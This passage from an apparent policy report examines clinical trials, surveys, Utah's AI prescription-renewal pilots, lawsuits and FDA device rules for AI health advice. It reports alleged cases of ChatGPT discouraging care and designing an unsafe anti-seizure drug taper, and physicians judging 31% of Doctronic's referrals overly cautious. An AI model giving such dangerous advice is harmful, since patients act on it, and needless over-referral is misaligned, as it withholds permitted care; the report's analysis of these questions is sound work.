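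None of the 100 conversations was stopped, which is encouraging but consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, there would have been as many as 43 stops if AMIE had spoken to all 1,452 patients with urgent appointments at the clinic during the study. The patients were also easier than average to handle safely, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Nobody needed to go to an emergency department, so the study can't show whether AMIE would send patients there when they need it, which was the main worry in the tests of ChatGPT Health.

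AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases analysed, and its first suggestion matched it in 56%. But the final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE. In 52 cases no test confirmed it, so it usually rested on the judgement of a doctor who may have read AMIE's suggestions before the appointment.

AMIE also wrote a plan of tests, treatment and follow-up for each patient, which the researchers kept from both patients and doctors. Physicians compared these plans with the doctors' plans in the patients' charts, without knowing which were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but rated the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

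The doctors could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only what the patient had typed. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this lack of information led AMIE to consider more diagnoses, and so to propose more tests than the patient needed. Access to records might help, but the result also points to a weakness in the studies with actors. Thorough plans scored well in those studies, and nobody had to pay for the proposed tests or take time off work to have them.

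Patients and doctors mostly liked AMIE. Doctors who had read the transcript completed 44 surveys. In 33 of these they called the transcript helpful for preparing, and in 25 they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did in the appointment. Patients felt more positive about AI afterwards, though fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential. The eight physicians who graded the conversations were co-authors of the paper, and they gave higher ratings than the patients did.

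In this single-arm study, every patient used AMIE. Such a study can reveal practical problems and obvious dangers, but it can't show a benefit, because nobody knows how the same patients would have fared without the chatbot. Many urgent complaints get better by themselves, and a patient who prepares for an appointment by writing notes may also arrive with a clearer story. To separate AMIE's effect from these other causes, researchers would have to randomly assign some patients to see the doctor without it. The title of Google's own announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), therefore goes beyond the evidence, though it is a reasonable guess based on what patients and doctors said in interviews.

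### Smaller and unfinished studies

MedEduChat is an agent connected to the Mayo Clinic's electronic records that explains prostate cancer to patients in terms of their own case. Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent*, tried it with three clinicians and 15 patients whose cancer had not spread. They evaluated it for patient education, which is less risky than choosing treatment, and did not test whether it improved patients' health. Fifteen patients are enough to find out whether people can use such a tool, but not whether it is safe. If the agent seriously misled one patient in 20, there would be a 46% chance that none of the 15 were misled.

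Randomised trials of open-ended chatbots for patients are starting to appear. Brodeur and colleagues cite one by Tao and colleagues, in which patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. Consultations became more efficient, and care seemed better coordinated. These improvements are useful to a clinic, but they don't show that patients recovered faster.

Google is attempting a larger test with Included Health, an American company that provides care by video and phone. In February, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that they would recruit patients across the US and compare care involving Google's AI with standard practice. Google Research later said the study had ethics approval, and Google has since said the trial has launched. Neither company appears to have published results. The announcement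 doesn't give the number of patients or the main outcome, so it isn't clear whether the trial will measure patients' health or only the quality of the consultations.

### Would the narrow results carry over?

Of these systems, only the insulin assistant clearly improved a measure of health compared with usual care. It also had the least freedom. Narrow protocols may work better than general systems, but the trials differed in how much room patients had to improve. The insulin patients started with poorly controlled blood sugar and were getting few dose changes, whereas about 98% of Penda's patients had no treatment failure even without the tool.

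An AI tool with a narrow task can also fail to improve results. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, describes a test of ABC4D, an AI calculator that learns from a person's past results to suggest insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. Participants used it for 12 weeks and an ordinary calculator for another 12. Their time in the target blood sugar range improved no more with ABC4D than with the ordinary calculator, and they accepted 79% of ABC4D's suggested mealtime doses and 94% of the ordinary calculator's.

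ABC4D was tested against a stronger control group than the Stanford assistant was. Everyone in the ABC4D trial had a calculator to help with each dose, while the Stanford patients in usual care got fewer than two dose changes in eight weeks. Together, the trials suggest that most of the benefit comes from adjusting doses often by a reasonable rule, and that a more sophisticated rule adds little.

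If so, the approach should carry over best to conditions that patients can measure at home and that respond to treatment within days or weeks. Nayak and colleagues suggest it for other diabetes drugs, high blood pressure and heart failure. It would help Paul less with his statin, because he needs a cholesterol blood test every few months at most and his main decision is whether to take the drug at all.

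For the 79-year-old woman with five diseases, software could adjust each drug by its own rule, but lowering her blood pressure and blood sugar to strict targets could make her more likely to faint or fall. Someone would have to decide how strict each target should be and which treatments to leave out. In the insulin trial, clinicians made that kind of decision before patients used the assistant, and they later changed the protocol for 4 of the 16 patients. No trial has tested whether an AI system can make these decisions instead.

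A general agent could still use narrow protocols. It could talk to the patient, collect readings and notice new symptoms, while fixed rules controlled the doses and a clinician approved the targets. Updoc's design for ARPA-H is similar. A trial of such a system would need to compare it with usual care and with the rules alone, delivered by something as simple as the Stanford speaker. Without the second comparison, nobody would know whether the agent had added anything to the rules.

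## Use outside trials: surveys, prescribing pilots and reported harm

While researchers prepare larger trials, tens of millions of Americans already ask AI about their health. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a similar 34% in a Pew Research Center poll of 3,488 adults in June. In the KFF poll, more people had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%). Many search engines now show AI-written summaries, so some people read AI advice without seeking it.

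| Use of AI | KFF: share of US adults, past year | Pew: share of US adults, ever |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up symptoms or their cause | 27% | 25% |
| Understanding lab results | 19% (includes other tests and diagnoses) | 20% |
| Learning about treatments | 19% | 22% |
| Deciding whether to see a doctor | 16% | 15% |

Neither poll reports which decisions people would let AI make alone. Most of these uses are requests for information, but the last is a form of triage, which the Oxford participants got right less than half the time. In the KFF poll, 13% of all adults had uploaded personal medical information to AI tools, such as test results or doctors' notes, which a personal protocol would need.

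### Who asks, and who then sees a clinician

One argument for personal protocols is that many people would otherwise get no expert advice. Polls suggest that a minority of current users are in this position. Among people who had used AI for health, KFF found that 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Each group is about 6% of all adults. Among users under 30, 38% lacked a provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 or older.

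Most users (65%) wanted a quick answer. In the Pew poll, people with high incomes were more likely to use chatbots for health than people with low incomes (48% against 28%). Only 17% of people aged 65 or older used them, although older people are the most likely to have several conditions. Among respondents to a West Health–Gallup survey who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not, according to HealthDay (2026).

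In the KFF poll, 58% of people who asked AI about their physical health later saw a clinician, as did 42% of those who asked about their mental health. About one US adult in eight asked AI about their physical health and did not then see a clinician. Skipping the visit may have saved time for someone with a cold and dangerously delayed care for someone with a blood clot, but the poll can't show how many people were in each position.

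Users are mostly satisfied. In the Pew poll, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. But people can judge whether an answer was quick and clear more easily than whether it was correct. Similarly, GPT-4o's users in the Oxford experiment were enthusiastic about it, but their results did not match their enthusiasm.

A poll also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the advice improved anyone's health, and it misses people who were too ill to answer.

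### AI prescribing in Utah

In Utah, AI systems can authorise some prescriptions, which makes the state's pilots the nearest thing to autonomous health protocols in ordinary use. Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for a company while the office studies the results. There is a separate dispute over whether these tools are medical devices under federal law. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers four pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

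The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the terms for Nolla.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | October 2026 |
| What the AI can authorise | Renewals of nearly 200 common drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days | New acne prescriptions from a short list of treatments applied to the skin |
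| A physician approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

A Doctronic patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software compares the photograph with the patient's prescription history in Surescripts, a national network. It then asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. Finally, it applies clinical guidelines, which the agreement does not name, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. It can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

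Paul's doctor would still have to start his statin, but Doctronic's AI could renew it. The original drug list also includes 11 of the 12 drugs in the 79-year-old woman's plan, all except glyburide. The AI is supposed to check for interactions, so it should detect the conflict between her naproxen and aspirin, but it could only renew the naproxen or refer her to a physician. The American College of Physicians objects that renewals are often more complex than they look, and that a renewal request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse.

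Nolla's patients pay $4.99 a month and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The AI uses these to recommend an acne treatment, then checks on the patient every week. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that clinicians take over if patients don't improve or need a drug that isn't applied to the skin. Acne is a sensible condition to start with, because patients can see whether the treatment is working and are unlikely to need hospital care if a cream doesn't work.

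In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Fadul says that Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. The company does not appear to have published results from patients in the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability in its terms of service for harm caused by the AI's output.

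### Doctronic's first results

In May, Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. The company's own physicians had reviewed the AI's decisions, though the state has since started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the main figures:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases.
- The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest.
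- After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.
- When the AI referred a case for clinical reasons, physicians agreed 69% of the time and called the other 31% of referrals overly cautious.

The 91% is a fairer measure of agreement than the 97%. The second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the figure but not lower it. If second physicians had also checked the approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some of those too. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, has a more useful comparison. It reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

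Agreement also depends on what the AI asked, because the physicians judged whether each renewal was appropriate from the information it had collected. If the AI had failed to find out that a patient on blood pressure drugs was fainting, the reviewer might also have approved the renewal.

The five-month results probably come from no more than 250 patients, because Doctronic was still in the first phase, which covers that many, seven months into the pilot. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would save physicians' time, but it would also change how the system makes decisions, so the 91% figure would no longer apply.

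About three months after the launch, Utah reported that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards greatly limited the danger to typical users.

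A licensed practitioner had to authorise every renewal during this period, so the safety record covers the AI and the practitioner together and provides little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most measures of patients' outcomes to later phases. It had received anecdotal reports that people liked being able to request renewals at any hour and in several languages.

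### The argument over oversight

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of Doctronic's agreement only after the fact, and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. According to its slides, the state has also removed one drug from the list and strengthened the requirements on health records and continuity of care.

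The second phase will be a harder test, because the AI will issue renewals before a physician sees them. Under the agreement, physicians will then review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases. The smaller review would be more likely to miss uncommon errors. If the AI made a serious mistake in one renewal in 200, physicians reviewing 1,000 renewals would expect to see about five such mistakes, while those reviewing 100 would have a 61% chance of seeing none.

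Doctors outside the pilot may not notice mistakes either. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert the doctor who first prescribed the drug when it is renewed, and leaves it to patients to tell them. Doctronic does send the information to Surescripts, so a doctor whose records connect to that network could find it.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

People have also accused general-purpose chatbots of causing serious harm. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco County Superior Court. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he also accuses the company of practising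 medicine without a licence. OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals.

In October the parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI in a California state court, claiming that ChatGPT had misled her. Wan sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that the chatbot helped her reduce lamotrigine, a drug that prevents seizures, from 400 mg towards zero, and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors said the plan was unsafe. She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, her parents argue that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine when it designed the tapering schedule.

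People who take their drugs as prescribed can also die this way, so the court may have to consider how much the taper contributed. The alleged advice was still far more dangerous than a vague answer about symptoms, because it gave her a schedule to follow. Doctronic's rules would not allow its AI to produce such a plan, because lamotrigine isn't on the company's original list and the AI can't change doses.

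A third lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law when it advised a man on mental health treatment (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida had sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The alleged harms include giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions and failing to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

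No court appears to have ruled on any of these claims. A lawsuit can still produce valuable evidence, because the parties may have to disclose full conversations that researchers rarely see.

### Published cases of harm and benefit

Doctors have described a few cases in medical journals. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, developed paranoia and hallucinations, and went to hospital. His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, it mentioned bromide without a specific health warning, but they couldn't tell whether the man had received the same answer, or whether he had asked about food at all.

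*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (2024) describes a man who put off seeking care for a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain after asking the chatbot about his symptoms.

AI advice has also helped people. In 2023 the American news programme *Today* reported on a boy who had seen 17 doctors over three years for chronic pain. His mother entered details from his MRI report into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis and operated. In the Kenyan clinics, AI Consult seems to have helped a clinical officer detect an infant's heart defect.

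The boy's mother had a detailed scan report and took the suggestion to a specialist, who could check it before anyone acted. The man with bromide poisoning changed his diet without such a check. Although there are few such cases, a developer could reasonably conclude from them that a tool should be more cautious about advice people can carry out alone, such as changing a dose or replacing a food, than about questions to take to a doctor.

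### Why these cases give no rate

To calculate a rate of harm, researchers need to know how many people AI advice harmed and how many people received it. Lawsuits and case reports include only some of the people harmed, and they don't show how many received advice. People are more likely to sue if their injury was severe, they saved the conversation and a lawyer thinks they can win. Journals prefer to publish unusual cases, and news programmes remarkable recoveries. A person who waits an extra day to treat an infection and then recovers may never connect the delay with a chatbot.

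The same few cases are therefore compatible with very different levels of danger. KFF's results imply that roughly 75 million US adults asked AI about their physical health in a year. If each asked ten questions, AI gave 750 million answers. If one answer in a million caused serious harm, there would be 750 injuries a year, compared with seven or eight if the rate were one in 100 million. A handful of lawsuits could fit either figure, because nobody knows what share of injured people sue.

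Even an accurate count would not show whether AI did more good than harm. Some people stop their medicines without asking a chatbot, and another doctor might eventually have diagnosed the boy. Researchers would have to estimate what each person would have done without the tool, or compare similar groups of people with and without it.

A reporting system that could produce a rate would need to record:

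1. how many people asked for each kind of advice, including those who had no problem afterwards
2. the product, the model version and the full conversation, with the patient's consent
3. what the person did next, and whether they had already planned to do it
4. what happened to their health, from medical records where possible
5. a clinician's judgement of whether the advice contributed, using the same standard for harm and benefit

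Utah's agreement with Doctronic already covers some of this. The company must submit monthly figures on approved and refused renewals and on how often physicians agree. It must also report complaints and any adverse health outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware". But it may never learn that a patient had a stomach bleed after a naproxen renewal if the patient goes to a hospital where the staff have never heard of Doctronic.

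The state could reduce this problem by contacting a random sample of patients a month after their renewals and checking their hospital records. It could compare these patients with similar ones whose own doctors had renewed the same drugs. A company that runs a general chatbot would first have to identify conversations about health and ask those users for permission to follow up. People who agreed might differ from those who refused, but the results would still be more informative than lawsuits and success stories.

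## Device regulation and medical licensing

Anyone who writes treatment plans for patients like Paul normally needs a state licence to practise medicine. Legislators wrote the licensing laws for people, so US law controls medical software mainly through device regulation. If a program counts as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective. Whether a guideline-based tool counts as a device depends largely on what its maker says it is for and who receives its advice.

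### Intended use

Federal law defines a device as a product intended for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease, or for affecting how the body works. The FDA judges a product's intended use from its labels, advertising, other statements by the company and how the company distributes it. In a 2022 policy on software, the FDA gives the example of an app that switches on a small light. The app isn't a device if the company sells it for general lighting, but it is one if the company promotes it to doctors for examining patients.

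General chatbots benefit from this rule. OpenAI says that ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals, and MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's authority. ChatGPT can therefore, without any federal review, tell Paul to ask for a statin, while a company that advertised a "statin adviser" might need permission to give him the same answer.

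The FDA's requirements for device makers depend on the device's risk. Makers of the lowest-risk devices (class I) must register, follow quality rules and report problems. Most class II devices also need FDA clearance before sale, and class III devices need full approval.

### The exemption for clinicians' tools

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that a tool must meet:

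1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical practice guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

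The rule on images and patterns excludes software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous blood sugar monitor, because the stream counts as a pattern, although a single laboratory result counts as medical information. Ordinary photographs count as medical images if software analyses them for a medical purpose, so Nolla's acne tool would not qualify.

To let professionals review the basis for a recommendation, the FDA suggests that the software identify the guideline and its date or version, list the patient data it used, show how those data match the guideline's criteria, and point out anything missing. CPGPrompt's log of questions and answers would make this information fairly easy to provide. A model that reads a whole guideline and writes a plan can cite its sources, but its explanation may not reflect how it reached the recommendation.

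Tools for urgent decisions don't qualify, because the professional has too little time to check them. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure.

Advice addressed to a patient can't meet these conditions. The law exempts only recommendations to a health professional, which the FDA takes to mean someone licensed, registered or certified to provide care. There is also no professional to review the reasoning. The FDA therefore treats software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers as a device. One of its examples is an app that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose from their food, blood sugar and planned exercise.

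Under its 2022 policy, the FDA does not enforce the rules for low-risk apps that coach people with conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure on diet and exercise, or remind them to take medicines on a schedule someone else has set. It takes the same approach to tools that use a person's age, sex and habits to pass on screening and prevention advice from established authorities, and to questionnaires that suggest possible conditions or where to seek care.

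These exceptions cover much of what a personal protocol would contain, as well as a form of triage. However, the FDA issued the policy two months before ChatGPT's release, with simpler symptom checkers in mind.

### What changed in January 2026

According to the National Law Review (2026), the FDA reissued its guidances on decision support and general wellness on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. FDA guidances are not binding. They describe how the agency intends to apply the law, and the agency can change them much more easily than Congress can change a statute.

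The FDA's previous decision support guidance, from 2022, suggested that software give professionals a prioritised list of options instead of one specific treatment. The agency wanted to reduce automation bias, according to the law firm Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023). Critics, including the current chair of the Senate health committee, argued that the guidance imposed conditions that Congress had not written into the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

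The FDA still says that software giving a specific treatment instruction falls outside the exemption. But it no longer intends to enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. Its examples include several tools much like those that developers are already building:

| Tool for a professional | FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules | FDA would still enforce them |
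|---|---|---|
| Treatment plan for cognitive impairment | The plan uses the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and the patient's preferences | The software also analyses brain scans |
| Care pathway for low back pain | The pain is chronic | The pain follows an injury and may need immediate treatment |
| Risk of a cardiovascular event | The estimate uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The estimate covers the next 24 hours |

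The cognitive impairment tool is close to a personal health protocol, except that a professional must review, revise and finalise the plan. This change helps developers because a protocol usually contains one plan rather than several alternatives.

However, the phrase "only one option is clinically appropriate" doesn't fit conditional recommendations, or decisions like Paul's, where guideline bodies disagree. A cautious developer would still show the options in these cases.

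The wellness guidance covers low-risk products that encourage healthy living. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) explains that under the new version, these can include wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood sugar or oxygen levels without piercing the skin. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), such a product can't refer to diagnostic thresholds or give treatment guidance. It may suggest seeing a professional when a reading is outside the usual range, but it can't name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

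Paul's watch could therefore show that his estimated blood pressure had risen and suggest he get it checked. It couldn't tell him that he might have high blood pressure, or that the increase had put him over the Task Force's threshold for a statin. A wellness product can't provide a guideline-based plan, though it can collect data for one.

### One tool in three versions

Suppose a company builds software from the Task Force's statin recommendation and sells three versions of it.

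| Version | What it produces for Paul's case | Who reads it | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | A plain account of who should consider a statin, with questions to ask a doctor | Paul | Not a device |
| Clinician's adviser | Paul's ten-year risk of 10.4%, the recommendation that applies, the data used and a list of suitable statins | Paul's doctor | Partly exempt, with no enforcement for the rest |
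| Patient's adviser | "Your risk is 10.4%. Start a moderate-intensity statin and have your cholesterol checked again" | Paul | Device |

The explainer counts as patient education. The FDA allows such software to select information to suit the person, so it could show Paul the statin advice because he is 55 and smokes. It could also help him prepare questions for his doctor.

The clinician's adviser matches two of the FDA's examples. The first, a list of cholesterol-lowering drugs based on a patient's cholesterol and demographic details, is exempt. The second, a long-term cardiovascular risk score, is a single specific output, so it depends on the FDA's decision not to enforce. The company would also have to give the doctor enough information to check the advice.

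The patient's adviser is a device because it recommends treatment to a patient based on the patient's own data, even if it uses the same code as the clinician's adviser. If the company put all three versions in one app, the FDA could review the patient's adviser without treating the explainer as a device.

Changing the wording would not necessarily help. In 2026 the FDA acknowledged that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI companies, agreed but complained that the FDA had not explained what would. A developer could reasonably ask whether "people with your risk usually benefit from a statin" counts as explanation or as advice to the patient.

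### Why general models fit device review badly

Device review works best for a product that does one task and stays the same. For example, a company whose software looks for tumours on scans can test it on a fixed set of scans and give the FDA the results. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Bressman, a senior fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, points out that a single generative model may interpret blood tests, choose doses and advise people on managing a disease. Bressman considers this closer to a clinician's work than to a device's.

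No company could test every combination of illnesses, drugs and questions that such a model might encounter. The model may also answer the same question differently on different days.

Updates also make AI tools harder to regulate, because test results for one version may not apply to the next. Many medical companies build their products on another company's model. They may not know how the model works, and if its owner changes it, the advice their patients receive could change too.

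A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. The agency has given "breakthrough" status to a few generative tools, including software that drafts chest X-ray reports, but this status does not authorise a company to sell them.

Some generative AI products reach patients without the usual FDA authorisation. An FDA pilot called TEMPO lets companies collect data from real use without first obtaining it, and one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added AI-written wellness advice in 2024 and said it didn't need to submit the feature for review.

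### The FDA's request for comments

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), it contains 26 questions and a section on agents. The paper is not a rule or a draft rule, and it states that it does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

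According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper suggests judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. An agent that changed the 79-year-old woman's blood pressure drugs by itself would rank high on both measures, while a tool that reminds Paul's doctor about a cholesterol test would rank low.

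Before sale, a device would go through a "competency assessment" loosely based on how doctors qualify. The maker would run benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use. After sale, the maker might have to monitor both its own product and the general model it is built on. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for better monitoring afterwards.

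The owner of a general model could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about it, which the agency could consult when reviewing products built on that model. This would not authorise the model for medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that each device company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation (AMA, *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*). Nearly everyone in the debate could accept that principle, but they disagree about how to measure risk and who should do the work.

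The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA not to assume that a tool is riskier just because a patient uses it. It argued that information for a later appointment is much less dangerous than advice to change a medicine immediately. It also preferred testing tools on specific tasks to measuring their general competence. It wanted the FDA to count the harm from sending people to hospital unnecessarily as well as the harm from failing to send people who need to go. ChatGPT Health made both kinds of error in the Mount Sinai test.

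Groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

Some developers also want clearer rules. Sharif Vakili, chief executive of Updoc, which is building one of ARPA-H's agents, praised the discussion paper. He told MedTech Dive that without FDA leadership, companies face either conflicting rules or irresponsible competitors who provoke a backlash.

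### State licensing and prescribing law

States decide who may practise medicine and who may prescribe drugs. Doctors must complete approved training and pass exams, and other professionals, such as nurse practitioners, can prescribe within limits that differ by state. Software that writes a prescription therefore raises a question of state law even if the FDA does not object.

Utah has avoided that question by relaxing its own rules for particular companies. But a state can't waive federal law, and Bressman argues that Doctronic's renewal system is a device under the FDA's own guidance. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. When Bressman wrote in April, the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot.

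There are reasonable arguments for and against FDA authority over Doctronic's prescription-renewal system. The FDA often says that it does not regulate the practice of medicine. But the Cures Act exempts only software that supports a professional from device regulation, and Doctronic's system is meant eventually to issue renewals before a physician sees them. A bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval. Bressman takes the bill as a sign that the law is at least unsettled, though Congress could also pass such a bill simply to remove doubt.

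Other states have restricted how AI presents itself or what it may do:

- **California** has a law, Assembly Bill 489, against AI systems that use titles or wording to suggest that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Another California law prohibits using AI to deny insurance coverage.
- **Illinois** bans AI therapy chatbots.
- **North Carolina** legislators have proposed requiring a licence for chatbots that deal substantially with health information.

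The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, cites most of these as examples of a growing patchwork of state rules. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, states were considering more than 250 bills on health AI in 2026.

Laws against posing as a clinician address only part of the danger. California's law might stop a company from calling its product "Dr Statin", but the product could recommend the same wrong dose under another name. A clear label may still help people judge how much to trust the advice.

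### Who is liable for a wrong plan

Suppose Paul's plan recommends the statin simvastatin but doesn't account for an antibiotic he has just started, which can make simvastatin build up and damage his muscles. If he is injured, he could sue several parties.

If a doctor prescribes a drug on software's advice and it harms the patient, the doctor is the most obvious defendant in a malpractice case. The court asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have. Having followed the software's recommendation is a weak defence, particularly if the tool is exempt from device regulation, because the exemption assumes that doctors check the advice and use their own judgement. This helps explain why provider groups want developers to take more responsibility.

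The clinic or hospital could also be liable, either for its employee's mistake or for choosing and monitoring the software carelessly. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, law professor I. Glenn Cohen says people in major hospital systems put the cost of vetting a complex new algorithm at $300,000 to $500,000. Many small hospitals can't afford that, and Cohen says the vast majority of medical AI is not reviewed by any federal regulator.

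Paul could sue the developer for negligence or for selling a defective product. The developer might reply that the doctor made the final decision, that software is a service, not a product, or that its answers are protected speech. With the patient's adviser, the first argument would be much harder to make, because no doctor would have been involved.

The R Street Institute suggests that Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, could also protect AI companies, since chatbots respond to what users enter. It concedes that the law as written may not cover all generative AI. The argument looks weak for a personal plan, because the software would have written the advice, even if it used the blood pressure Paul entered.

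R Street also proposes that people give special consent before using AI for personal medical advice without a doctor, and argues that this would settle many questions of liability. Paul could consent knowing that the software makes mistakes, but he would still have no way of knowing that it had missed the antibiotic. Utah, by contrast, does not allow Nolla to disclaim liability.

FDA review can also affect these cases. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that full premarket approval protects a device maker from many claims under state law. The simpler clearance that most class II devices receive usually does not. No generative AI device has received either approval or clearance. The pending lawsuits against OpenAI may lead to the first rulings on liability for consumer chatbots.

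### The EU and the UK

European law has no equivalent of the Cures Act exemption. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that uses a patient's data to inform treatment decisions is generally a device, whether a doctor or a patient reads the advice. An approved outside body must assess most such software before it is sold. The clinician's adviser and the patient's adviser would both count as devices, but the explainer probably would not.

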